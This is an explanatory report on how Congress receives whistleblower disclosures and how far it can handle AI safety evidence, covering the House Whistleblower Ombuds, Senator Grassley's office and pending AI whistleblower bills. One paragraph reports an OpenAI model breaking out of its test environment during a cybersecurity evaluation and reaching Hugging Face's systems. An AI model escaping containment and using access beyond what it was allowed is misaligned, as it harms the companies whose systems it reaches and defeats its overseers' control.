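# How the US Congress Receives Whistleblower Reports, and Whether It Can Handle Technical AI Safety Reports

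## Who in Congress can receive a report from a company insider

A whistleblower is someone, usually inside the organisation concerned, who discloses evidence of wrongdoing or serious danger. Someone who works for a private company can take such evidence to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a journalist or Congress. Congress can question executives in public, demand documents, press regulators to act and change the law, but it cannot prosecute or fine a company. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, took evidence to Congress in 2021 and testified to a Senate subcommittee that October about the company's internal research.

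No central office in Congress receives reports from company insiders. Congress has 535 voting members, each with a personal staff, and 36 standing committees (20 in the House of Representatives and 16 in the Senate), each with its own staff. A whistleblower chooses one or more of these offices, none of which has to help, and the choice matters a good deal. *Working with Policymakers as a Whistleblower*, a guide from The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, warns that many congressional offices are overwhelmed, have no official process for such reports and may be a poor first point of contact.

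Member offices and committee offices read whistleblower reports and decide whether to act on them. Outsiders easily confuse them with two other bodies. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, a nonpartisan support office, advises House staff on working with whistleblowers but takes no reports. The Senate has no equivalent. The Senate Whistleblower Protection Caucus is a group of senators who promote stronger whistleblower laws. Some people both promote legislation and receive reports. For example, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, writes whistleblower bills and chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, which can investigate.

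### Member offices and committee offices

A member office is the personal staff of one representative or senator, in Washington and in the home district or state. Much of its work is casework, which means helping constituents with federal agency problems, such as a late benefit payment or a stalled visa application. A caseworker is often the first person to read a whistleblower's message, and may never have seen one before.

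Each committee covers a defined range of subjects, and its staff tend to know those subjects better than staff in members' personal offices do. Some committees employ lawyers and investigators who work only on oversight, which means examining how agencies and companies behave. No single committee has jurisdiction over all of AI. Much of it falls to the Commerce Committee in the Senate, and to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee in the House. The judiciary and homeland security committees of both chambers also claim jurisdiction over parts of it.

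Every committee has a majority staff, who work for the chair, and a minority staff, who work for the ranking member. The chair comes from the party that controls the chamber, and the ranking member is the committee's leading member from the other party. The two staffs generally have separate inboxes, so a message sent to one may not reach the other. When control of a chamber changes after an election, the two staffs switch roles.

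The committee chair holds most of the formal power. The chair decides which hearings the committee holds, and on most House committees can issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, without the other party's agreement. Senate committees more often require a vote or the consent of the ranking member, who leads the minority party on the committee. A ranking member can ask a company for documents in writing, publish what the minority staff find, and question witnesses at the chair's hearings. In the House, the minority can also insist on a day of hearings with its own witnesses. The minority cannot compel anyone to answer. A member with no leadership post on the committee gets a few minutes of questions at each hearing and can send letters, which a company is free to ignore.

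According to a guide by The Signals Network, committees sometimes subpoena a willing whistleblower because speaking under legal compulsion puts the person in a better position if the employer later alleges breach of a non-disclosure agreement. Only an office with subpoena power can do this. The guide adds that Congress cannot protect anyone from being sued, but members can speak up publicly or privately to discourage the company from suing.

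### Constituents and oversight sources

People who write to Congress about their employer may want to report wrongdoing or to get help against retaliation. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Guidance for Members on Working with Whistleblowers* tells members to expect both kinds of request, from constituents and from "other sources". By custom, offices do casework only for the people they represent, but they can use information for an investigation from someone who lives anywhere. An engineer in San Francisco who wants help with a stalled complaint at the Department of Labor would normally go to her own representative or to one of California's two senators. If she has test results that contradict her company's public statements, she can take them to a senator from another state, such as Iowa.

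Often she will be both, since employers have most reason to fire the people with the best evidence. A member office may then handle her report as casework. The Ombuds guidance warns members against treating the two as the same, because a whistleblower matter can last much longer, may call for extra precautions against retaliation, and involves specific laws on communication with Congress and the House's own confidentiality rule.

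### Why people choose one office over another

The Signals Network gives three usual reasons for approaching a particular member. The member may lead on the subject. Haugen, for example, worked with the offices of members who had focused on technology oversight and sat on the relevant committees. The member may have a record on whistleblowing, through the caucus or past cases. Or the member may represent the place where the whistleblower lives or works.

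These reasons often point to different offices. The local representative has the clearest motive to help but may not sit on any committee with a say over AI. A member with a long record of defending whistleblowers may have no staff who can read an evaluation log. A senator who knows the subject well may be in the minority and unable to demand documents. The guide also repeats a test from *The Corporate Whistleblower's Survival Guide*, a 2011 handbook by Tom Devine and Tarek Maassarani, which is whether the office kept following up on past whistleblowers' cases after press coverage faded. An insider can check this in old newspapers and with advocacy groups that regularly deal with the staff. The handbook adds that allies are easier to find when an issue has a solid constituency or offers public visibility. By that measure, a report about children and chatbots would attract allies more easily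 than one about a flaw in a monitoring system.

### What protects an AI company employee today

Anyone may write to Congress, because the First Amendment guarantees a right to petition the government. But the amendment does not restrain private employers, who can dismiss most American workers for any reason that no law forbids. An employee therefore needs to make a protected disclosure, which is a report that a specific law shields from retaliation by the employer. Whether an email qualifies depends on the law, particularly on which people, subjects and recipients it covers.

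Whistleblowers at AI companies have to rely on a patchwork of laws because, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, there is no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers warnings of danger even where nobody has broken a law, but only for government employees. Private-sector laws generally cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, may help staff of listed companies with AI products, and it names members and committees of Congress among the permitted recipients. But as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains, the disclosure has to involve securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of the rules of the Securities and Exchange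 Commission, the financial markets regulator. An engineer could perhaps bring a safety warning under the Act by arguing that the company had misled its investors about the risk, but the fit is awkward, and the Act wouldn't help if the company had misled nobody.

Most state laws have the same limit, though Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception. They write that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects safety disclosures only when the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

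A recent incident illustrates the gap. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model used a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body, because the warning would have been about a danger, not an offence. The same gap affects confidentiality, since the House rule against publicly identifying whistleblowers (Clause 21) applies only to people covered by certain federal whistleblower laws.

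### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

On 15 May 2025, Grassley introduced a bill to close this gap, together with Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, and four other senators from both parties. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, would forbid an employer to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish a worker for reporting an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a lapse that could let somebody steal state-of-the-art AI technology. The second includes any breach of federal law connected with AI and any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The worker need only reasonably believe that the conduct meets one of these definitions.

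The list of recipients explicitly includes Congress. A report to "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress" would count, as would a report to regulators, law enforcement or the worker's own managers. Helping with a congressional investigation would also count. An engineer choosing between congressional offices would have one less worry, because a report to a first-term representative would count in law as much as a report to the chair of a powerful committee.

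A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and, if 180 days passed without a final decision, could sue in federal court before a jury. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. An employment contract could not waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that Congress has passed similar protections one industry at a time, for nuclear energy in 1978 and later for airlines.

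The bill takes the phrase "substantial and specific" from the law for government employees. Sayidali and colleagues say that courts applying that law have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. LawAI, a legal research organisation, says the bill's most important feature is that it protects reports of danger even when no law has been broken. But AIWI, a group that works on AI whistleblowing, points out that the danger alone is not enough, because the bill defines the violation as the company's failure to respond appropriately. An employee who reports a hazard that the company is already studying would have to reasonably believe that the study is inadequate, and people inside a laboratory often disagree about that. The word "specific" may also cause difficulty. A log showing that someone switched off a safety monitor before a release would probably meet the standard, but a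 researcher's general fear that a training method will produce deceptive models might not.

The bill covers what an employer may do after an employee makes a report. It would not require any office that receives a report to read it, answer it, keep the sender's name secret or find someone who understands the evidence. Its sponsors see employers' conduct as the main obstacle. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) blames restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements for deterring AI employees from approaching the government, including Congress.

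### Where the legislation stands

The Senate sent S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) because the bill concerns employment. Grassley chairs a different committee, so he cannot schedule a vote in HELP. Twenty-two organisations, including The Signals Network, wrote to HELP's chair, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. As of May 2026, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on the bill-tracking site Bill Sponsor, showed no action after the referral. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the lead sponsor of the House companion bill, which the law firm Fisher Phillips lists as H.R. 3460. In June 2026, Obernolte also included a section on AI whistleblowers in a much larger discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

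That same month Grassley and Coons tried a faster route, an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. The act sets military policy each year, and because Congress almost always passes it, members try to attach unrelated measures to it. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists their amendment to the Senate's version as number 6115. Sayidali and colleagues describe its protections as nearly identical to those of S. 1792. They say it also extends protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors. The Record marks the amendment "ordered to lie on the table", which in the Senate means it is on file and a senator may call it up later. It was one of more than 200 amendments to the defence bill that senators filed that day.

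Senate Democrats then blocked the defence bill itself on 14 July in protest at the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its own version eight days later by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's text, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed a version to which it could have added the amendment. On 12 November, Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated measure on technology cooperation with Israel from the bill (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*).

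Neither whistleblower proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. The amendment's best remaining chance is for negotiators to include it in the final defence bill. S. 1792 will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

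## The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds

The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds has no authority to receive whistleblowers' evidence, although an ombudsman usually takes complaints from the public. It trains and advises the staff of member and committee offices, who do receive such evidence. It may send general guidance to a whistleblower who contacts it, but any help with a particular case must come through those staff, and depends on whether they ask for advice and follow it.

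### Creation and renewal

The House created the office on 9 January 2019, at the start of the 116th Congress, in the package of rules that each new House adopts. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, had supported several reforms in the package, and its *House of Representatives Adopts Whistleblower and Ethics Reforms for Itself* lists the office as the most notable of them.

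The office began work in 2020. Its annual reports, written by founding director Shanna Devine and her colleagues, are the main source on what it does. *Annual Report 2020*, by Devine, Jones and Whitty, says that in its first year the office was short of staff and worked mostly from home, but trained about 421 people and answered 60 requests for help with particular cases. House staff had little guidance before the office opened. *2021 Annual Report*, by Devine, Jones and colleagues, quotes a staff member who recalled that there had been "no manuals or on-call guidance".

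In January 2021 the House made the office permanent and changed "Ombudsman" in its name to the gender-neutral "Ombuds", as Schweller (2021) reported in *New Rule Prohibits House Members from Disclosing Identity of Whistleblowers*. The same rules package introduced Clause 21. The office's permanence is limited, because House rules lapse every two years with the Congress that adopted them. By custom each new House readopts the old rules with amendments. According to the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members, the House readopted them on 3 January 2025, and that resolution is the basis for the office's work in the 119th Congress. The next House will have to renew the office in January 2027.

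### Mandate, staff and money

The rules give the Ombuds two duties, neither of which involves investigation. It must draw up best practices for whistleblower intake, the first contact between a whistleblower and a House office, and train House offices in intake. The training has to cover how to set up a reporting system, keep whistleblowers' identities confidential, explain the relevant laws to staff and protect incoming information.

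The Committee on House Administration, which oversees the running of the House, directs the office's policy. It also caps the number of staff, approves their pay and receives a monthly financial report. The committee raised the cap from three to four in October 2022, according to *2022 Annual Report* by Devine, Jones and Whitty. The four posts, none of them technical, are a director, a deputy director, a deputy director of operations and a manager of relations with members and committees. In March 2021 a fellow joined briefly through TechCongress, a programme that places technologists in Congress, and the rules still let the office take on fellows for a limited time.

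Congress gave the office $750,000 for its first fiscal year, $1 million for its second, and $1.25 million for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026. The office doesn't spend all of it. Devine, Jones and colleagues report in *2025 Annual Report* that it spent about $908,000 in calendar year 2025, including $789,000 on staff. It also gave up $380,000 left over from an earlier year for other House priorities. All four posts are filled and money is left over, so the staffing cap seems to limit the office more than the budget does. To hire a permanent adviser who could read AI evaluation results, the Ombuds would have to give up an existing post or persuade the committee to raise the cap.

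### The four services

The Office reaches the most people through training. Its basic course, *Best Practices for Working with Whistleblowers*, takes an hour live and covers relations with whistleblowers, case management, the law and information protection. In 2025, 468 staff from 250 offices took it. Staff can then take recorded courses on narrower subjects, such as referral, or earn a ten-course certificate, which 47 people completed that year.

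In a case consultation, a House staff member who has received a message from a whistleblower can ask the Ombuds in confidence what to do next. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds lists the usual topics in *Congressional Services*: how to conduct intake and keep the source confidential, which law might apply, and where to refer the person, including which committees have jurisdiction. A caseworker with safety test results from an AI company could learn how to store the file, whether the sender has any legal protection, and which committee might want to see it. The list does not include judging whether the results show a danger, and the Ombuds has no position for someone who could make that judgment.

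The third service, intake process development, helps an office decide how it will handle whistleblowers before one contacts it. Ombuds staff advise on how to receive, prioritize, refer and follow up on messages, and they supply templates. They have also worked with other House support offices to introduce encrypted ways for whistleblowers to get in touch. This service has grown fastest, from 129 consultations with 101 offices in 2022 to 603 with 225 offices in 2025. Devine and colleagues link the increase to their effort to promote sound intake at the start of the new Congress.

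The Ombuds also advises House offices that are drafting whistleblower bills, without taking a position on the bills. It gave 12 such consultations to seven offices in 2022, but only one consultation in 2025. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and its House companion date from 2025, so at most one House office consulted the Ombuds on the AI bill that year.

The Ombuds' written advice on legislation may have had wider influence. The office's *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards*, a public list drawn from American and international law, cites at least one existing law, precedent or directive for each standard. One standard is that whistleblowers' rights should cover threats to the public interest. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) draws on these standards in its proposals for AI legislation. AIWI also raises a problem particular to the AI industry's workforce,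 much of which is not American. An employer that sponsors a worker's visa can threaten her right to stay in the country as well as her job, and courts cannot always intervene before the harm is done.

### How much of the House uses it

The Ombuds reports most of its figures as percentages of House offices without giving the total. The counts it publishes alongside them imply a total of about 487, which would fit the 441 member offices (435 representatives and six non-voting delegates) plus the separate majority and minority staffs of the committees.

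On that basis, 67% of offices, or roughly 325, used at least one of the four services in 2025. Training was used by 57% of offices and intake advice by 46%. The Ombuds gave 258 case consultations, about five a week, to 136 offices (28%). In 2022, 50% of offices used at least one service, so use has grown.

A higher figure, 83%, refers to two different measures. In 2025, 83% of offices had any direct contact with the Ombuds, which could be as slight as a conversation at an information table. According to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, 83% also used a service at some point in the two years of the previous Congress.

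These percentages also count an office as reached if one person there took a course. In 2025, 592 staff from 276 offices had some training, an average of about two per office. Many member offices divide their staff between Washington and one or more district offices, and the person who took the course may not be the one who opens an engineer's email.

The Ombuds is trying to address this through its liaison programme. It asks each House office to name an Office Whistleblower Liaison, or OWL, as its contact on whistleblower matters. It aimed to have liaisons in half of all offices by the end of 2025 and reached 44%, or 215 offices. That count includes offices that had named only a "point of contact". A liaison should still help an AI employee, because someone in the office is then more likely to know that whistleblower messages need special care.

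Use of the Ombuds is voluntary. Some staff who answered its early surveys wanted training to be mandatory, but the House has not required it. About a third of offices used none of the four services in 2025, and the annual reports do not name those offices. An outsider therefore can't look up whether a representative's staff have been trained, but can ask them.

The office also depends on annual funding. When its appropriation lapsed on 1 October 2025, during the government shutdown, it stopped all work until 12 November. House staff whose offices classed them as essential could still watch the recorded courses, but caseworkers could not call the Ombuds for advice on a difficult disclosure.

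### Whether the advice changes anything

The office judges its effect mainly by a year-end survey of staff who have dealt with it. In 2025, 107 people responded, 15% of those asked. Nearly all were satisfied, and 89% were "very satisfied". The table compares some of their other answers with those from two earlier years.

| Year-end survey | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 54 | 97 | 107 |
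| Response rate | 11% | 16% | 15% |
| Had used the intake service | 17% | 26% | 17% |
| More confident in working with whistleblowers | 89% | 76% | 84% |
| More confident in protecting their information | 58% | 60% | 39% |
| Office had strengthened its intake process | 37% | 39% (or would do so) | 8% |

The high scores for confidence are weak evidence because staff who found the Ombuds helpful had more reason to reply, and the survey did not go to offices that had never dealt with it. A caseworker may also feel better prepared and still forward an email that identifies its sender. The answers about protecting information matter more than the answers about confidence for someone at an AI company, where only a handful of people may have seen a given test result. In 2025, fewer than half of respondents reported any gain in protecting information.

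Only 8% of respondents in 2025, about nine people, said their office had strengthened its intake process, down from 37% in 2021. The 2025 figure may be low partly because most respondents had come for training and had not asked for help with intake, but this doesn't explain the fall, since the same share had used the intake service in 2021. Some offices may have fixed their procedures in earlier years and had nothing left to strengthen. Also, 64% of respondents in 2025 worked in district offices, up from 42% in 2021, and district staff may know less about procedures that a chief of staff sets in Washington. With samples this small and self-selected, the fall doesn't prove that the service has got worse. However, the 603 intake consultations in 2025 measure only activity, and there is little evidence of how many offices changed their practices.

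The survey's written comments are more informative about where intake goes wrong. One respondent said that staff find it hard to tell which correspondence "qualifies as a potential whistleblower complaint", and asked for examples. If an AI company employee writes that her employer shortened its testing before a release, a junior member of staff might file her message with letters giving opinions about AI. Other respondents asked the Ombuds to walk through cases from first contact to resolution. Staff have asked for more practical examples since the first survey in 2020. The office has since added interactive courses and workshops, and planned to promote them more in 2026.

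None of the four annual reports cited here records how many disclosures led to a letter or a hearing, how many sources stayed anonymous, or how many lost their jobs. This omission is understandable, since the office never deals with the disclosures directly and promises confidentiality to the staff who consult it. In 2021 Devine and colleagues acknowledged "the inherent difficulties of measuring value". Still, the office could ask the staff it advised, some months later, whether they had pursued the matter and whether the employer had found out who the source was. Totals from those answers would identify nobody, and a prospective whistleblower would learn far more from them than from a satisfaction score.

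### What it tells staff about the tech industry

Ombuds staff often send a fact sheet to a House office that has asked about a case. By the end of 2025, the Ombuds office had 14 fact sheets, each on one sector or a related issue. One of them, *Tech Industry Whistleblowing*, was among the papers the office posted or delivered to House offices that year. The series deals with law. *Healthcare Whistleblowing*, for instance, new in 2025, explains which protections against retaliation apply to healthcare workers in the private and public sectors.

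*Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, another Ombuds document, says that most private-sector workers have at least one whistleblower law written for their sector, but tech employees do not. It suggests that tech employees may be able to rely on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act or the Occupational Safety and Health Act "where appropriate". It does not mention AI.

Neither law fits an AI safety report well. Sarbanes-Oxley requires a link to fraud or to securities rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Act is about hazards to people at work, and a model that could help a stranger attack a power grid is mainly a hazard to people outside the company. The Act also gives a worker only 30 days to file a retaliation claim, while a government employee can have three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act. An engineer who loses her job after contacting Congress could lose her claim if she waits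 for a busy office to reply before she sees a lawyer.

The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds also warns staff about forms of retaliation that whistleblower laws often don't cover. An employer may keep an investigation of the whistleblower open for years or sue her for defamation. Someone may publish her personal details online. Most whistleblower laws deal with what an employer does to a person's job, so even a worker they cover may have no remedy for these other forms of retaliation. A caseworker who knows this is less likely to assure an AI employee that the law will protect her.

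### What an AI employee gets from the office

The Ombuds publishes a telephone number and an email address, and whistleblowers contact it directly. It may send them a list of government bodies and private organisations that could help, along with general advice on approaching Congress. All of this is on its website, where the whistleblower resources page had about 6,700 views in 2025. The most popular downloads included *Whistleblower Survival Tips*.

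The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds warns in *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working with Congress* that House offices may not be able to reply quickly or take up every matter. Its *Whistleblowing 101* recommends consulting an experienced lawyer. The Ombuds does not give legal advice itself.

An AI company employee would do better to send her evidence to the office of a House member or committee than to the Ombuds. The Ombuds will not investigate it, and sending it there might not count as a protected disclosure, because the Ombuds is neither a member nor a committee of Congress. Before sending any documents, she should ask the staff of the office she chooses to consult the Ombuds about how to handle them. The Ombuds will advise the staff in confidence, but they have to contact it themselves.

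## The Senate Whistleblower Protection Caucus and Senator Grassley's office

Senate staff have no equivalent of the Ombuds to call. The nearest substitutes are the Senate Whistleblower Protection Caucus and the office of its founder, Chuck Grassley. Only Grassley's office takes reports, and its staff have handled whistleblower cases for decades.

### What the caucus is

A congressional caucus is a voluntary group of members who share an interest. It has none of a committee's powers, so it cannot issue a subpoena, hold an official hearing or send a bill to the floor. Any such power its members have comes from their other posts.

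Grassley announced the caucus on 10 April 2014, the 25th anniversary of the Whistleblower Protection Act. He wanted "vigilant oversight" of the whistleblower laws and planned to spend six months recruiting colleagues (Wilmoth, 2014, *Senator Grassley Announces Senate Whistleblower Protection Caucus*). The caucus began work in February 2015 with ten senators, five from each party. Grassley was chairman and Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, was vice chairman.

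Chuck Grassley's office announced the caucus in *Grassley Leads Bipartisan Group of Senators in Launching Whistleblower Protection Caucus* (2015), saying it would promote protection for private-sector workers as well as government employees. The office also said the caucus would share information on whistleblower developments and "coordinate training and consultation for any Senate office" that needed help with a disclosure. That would have made it similar to the Ombuds the House created almost four years later.

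Little seems to have come of the training. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a study of how congressional staff deal with federal whistleblowers, *Key Practices for Congress to Consider When Receiving and Referring Information* (GAO, 2019). It asked several bodies about the training they gave staff, including the Senate ethics committee, the Congressional Research Service and two advocacy groups, but not the caucus. The caucus appears to have no staff, budget or address for submitting evidence, as its public announcements mention none, and senators' own staff do its work.

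Grassley and Wyden still lead the caucus, now as co-chairs, according to Government Executive's *New bills would extend whistleblower protections to more feds* (2026). Chuck Grassley's office (2023) named 18 members (nine Republicans, eight Democrats and one independent) and does not seem to have published a full list since. Two of those members, Tom Carper and Kyrsten Sinema, have left the Senate. Fifteen senators sponsored the caucus leaders' 2026 resolution, *Designating July 30, 2026, as "National Whistleblower Appreciation Day"* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and ten of them were on the 2023 list. Sponsorship does not establish membership, however, since four senators outside the caucus sponsored the 2023 version.

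### What the caucus produces

Grassley and Wyden introduce a resolution for National Whistleblower Appreciation Day every year. According to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, the Senate adopted the latest by unanimous consent on 30 July 2026, the day the two senators submitted it. These resolutions praise whistleblowers and encourage federal agencies to tell employees about their rights, but they don't change the law.

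The caucus has also produced joint letters, including one that Ron Wyden's office (2017) published with a list of at least 17 recipients, all federal departments or agencies. Its leaders' briefs to the Supreme Court may matter more to someone at a private company. In *Murray v. UBS*, Grassley and Wyden supported a bank employee who had sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Court ruled in 2024 that such employees need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate. That ruling would help an engineer at a listed AI company if her disclosure fell under the Act. In October 2025 the two senators filed another brief, on the standard of proof for federal employees whose job is to report wrongdoing.

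Caucus members introduce bills in their own names. Grassley introduced two bills for government workers in March 2026, and Wyden co-sponsored one of them. Grassley also wrote a bill with Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat on the 2023 list, to strengthen protection for employees of federal contractors. The Senate passed it in 2026. According to GAO, existing law already protects contractors' employees who tell Congress about "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Some AI developers have federal contracts, so this law may cover safety warnings from their staff, though an employer could argue that the danger must relate to the contract.

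The parties seem to cooperate less on individual cases. In his Senate speech *Whistleblowers*, Grassley (2025) complained that Democrats had not joined his efforts for whistleblowers at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and two federal departments. He said that no Democrats had come to two roundtables where his whistleblowers testified. If a source approaches one co-chair, the other may not take up the case.

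The House has also had a Whistleblower Protection Caucus. Two Democrats, Kathleen Rice and Jackie Speier, and two Republicans, Mike Coffman and Rod Blum, formed it in April 2016 to build support for whistleblower laws and advise other House offices on disclosures. It focused on government agencies. Speier was still co-chair in August 2020, according to i360Gov's *Lawmakers Look to Further Strengthen Whistleblower Protections*. All four founders have now left Congress, and it is unclear whether the caucus is still active. The Ombuds has taken over advising House staff.

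### How Grassley's office handles a report

Grassley draws on his personal staff and on the Judiciary Committee's majority staff, which includes investigators. His office invites whistleblowers to report "wrongdoing within federal agencies or misuse of public dollars" through a form on his Senate website. It asks for the nature of the complaint, the name of the government agency and at least an email address.

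An AI company employee would have trouble with this form because she has no agency to name unless her evidence concerns a government contract. She could telephone or write instead, since the office deals with people inside private companies, including two anonymous sources at Meta who worked with Grassley's staff. She should give a personal email address that her employer cannot monitor.

Grassley said in the 2025 speech that his office receives many whistleblower cases every day and that his investigative staff "run down the facts". He said some cases never become public because the situation demands it. His fullest account of how his staff check claims concerned the allegations against Brett Kavanaugh during his 2018 Supreme Court nomination. Committee staff interviewed 45 witnesses, took 25 written statements and wrote a report of more than 400 pages. Grassley said they found no evidence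 to support the allegations, and the committee made four criminal referrals for false statements and obstruction. The case was not typical, because it was part of a bitter confirmation fight, but it shows that Grassley will seek prosecution of people he believes have lied to his staff. An engineer should therefore separate what she saw in a log from what she infers about her managers' motives.

The speech was a reply to critics. A Justice Department whistleblower had accused Emil Bove, a senior official whom President Trump had nominated as a judge, and Grassley's office received the complaint the day before Bove's hearing. Grassley asked about it in his first question, and Bove denied the allegations under oath. One group accused Grassley of undermining the whistleblower, and the whistleblower and his lawyers criticised Grassley in the press. "My door is open to anyone," Grassley answered,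 but he would not "jump at every allegation". He had less than a day to check this one, so anyone who wants his staff to test technical evidence before a hearing would need to send it much earlier.

Once the staff think a claim is sound, the office usually sends a letter. Grassley may ask an agency for records, urge it to stop retaliating against someone, or tell it that a policy breaks whistleblower law. In November 2024 he wrote to the Federal Emergency Management Agency about reports that workers had told a disaster team to avoid homes with Trump signs. The agency later told his office that it had fired three employees. In 2026 he asked the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment policy, to correct a proposed non-disclosure form.

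Grassley also writes to companies, as in August 2024, when he asked OpenAI about its non-disclosure agreements. Such a letter shows an employer that a senator is watching, which may deter retaliation or make managers reconsider an unlawful contract. But a letter about one small team can make the source easier to guess.

### What the office has achieved

Chuck Grassley's office said in *Seven Leading Whistleblower Groups Praise Grassley's 'Proven' Record of Support for Whistleblowers* (2025) that he had helped secure "reinstatement and restitution" that year for at least 15 people at three agencies. He reported in *Grassley Celebrates Sunshine Week, Highlights Righteous Fight for Transparency* (Chuck Grassley's office, 2026) that the total was at least 16 by March 2026, and the cases he listed account for all of them.

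| Agency | People | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Revenue Service | 2 | Promotion to leadership posts | March 2025 |
| Customs and Border Protection | 3 | Promotion, back pay and restored credentials | May 2025 |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | 10 | Compensation agreements | August 2025 |
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives | 1 | New job and a financial settlement | Early 2026 |

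All of them worked for the government, and Grassley has far more influence over federal agencies than over a private AI company. Congress sets agencies' budgets and the Senate confirms their leaders, so a cabinet secretary who wants to please the chair of a powerful committee can promote a whistleblower or settle a claim.

Politics also helped, since all 16 settlements and promotions came under the Trump administration and Grassley blamed most of the retaliation on the Biden administration. Mark Jones, one of the three border officials, said Grassley's staff had fully vetted his allegations and raised them with the Biden administration, but the remedy came only after the change of president. Still, the three men's statements in *Whistleblowers Laud Grassley's Advocacy for Transparency and Accountability*, from Grassley's office, describe persistence that few whistleblowers can expect from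 Congress. The case had been open for more than seven years and Jones's own representatives had dismissed his requests for help, but Grassley's staff kept meeting the three men.

In May 2026, Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee called the FBI settlements a "shakedown scheme" and argued that the FBI had properly disciplined some of the agents. Grassley replied in *Democrat Attacks Against Whistleblowers Are a Disgrace* (2026) that an inspector general had cleared one official accused of joining the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that the man had got his job back. He added that Politico had found some of the Democrats' claims undocumented. People could judge even an AI employee's purely technical complaint by the party of the senator who takes it up.

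The office also reported these results itself, and it does not publish how many people asked for help. Chuck Grassley's office (2026), in *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day*, said it had "quietly assisted many other whistleblowers", which outsiders cannot check. If many cases arrive every day, 16 successes in about a year must be a small fraction of them, although many of those cases may have been weak or needed no remedy.

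In one recent case involving a private company, the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation, told Grassley's office that the bank Credit Suisse had obstructed an internal investigation of Nazi-linked accounts. Grassley held a bipartisan hearing in February 2026, more than a year after the disclosure, and said at least 890 accounts linked to Nazi officials had come to light. So his staff can turn a complaint about a company into a public inquiry. But the source was an outside organisation with no job to lose, and the evidence was historical. A year's delay would be too long for a warning about a model that a company plans to release next month.

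### Whether the Senate should have its own Ombuds

Senate staff can read the public guidance from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, but they cannot ask the office for advice on a case. A San Francisco engineer who took her report to her House representative instead of a California senator would therefore be working with staff who could get confidential help from the office.

The idea of a Senate whistleblower office has received little attention. In 2019 the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, said it had urged Congress to create a whistleblower ombudsman and noted that the House had already committed to one. It called the ombudsman a best practice from GAO's report, though GAO made no formal recommendations. No senator appears to have introduced a proposal for a Senate office since then. The American Governance Institute's *Policy Proposals to Consider for Inclusion in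 the FY 2027 Appropriations Bills* (2026) includes four Senate-only items, on subjects such as staff pay and captions, but no whistleblower office.

One argument for a Senate counterpart to the House whistleblower office is that senators' staff receive the same kinds of messages as House staff and can make the same mistakes with a source's identity. GAO heard that some whistleblowers work with several congressional offices at once, so a careless Senate office could expose someone whom a House office had protected. A permanent, nonpartisan adviser would also keep its knowledge when a senator retired or a committee changed hands. It would be cheap too, since the House whistleblower office spent less than $1 million in 2025.

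Nobody seems to have published a case against it, perhaps because nobody has needed to. One possible objection is that the Senate has only 100 members and already has experienced investigators who can teach newer staff. Staff of several committees told GAO that direct experience was important for working well with whistleblowers. But a caseworker dealing with her first whistleblower lacks that experience, and the investigators who could teach her may work for the other party.

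Senate offices also guard their independence. According to the American Governance Institute, a shared staff directory for Congress has stalled in the Senate because some people there insist that each office consent before anyone shares its staff data. Offices that resist a directory would be unlikely to accept compulsory training. A Senate Ombuds would probably have to be voluntary, with the same limits as the House one, but it would still be worth having for staff who want advice.

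### How much depends on one senator

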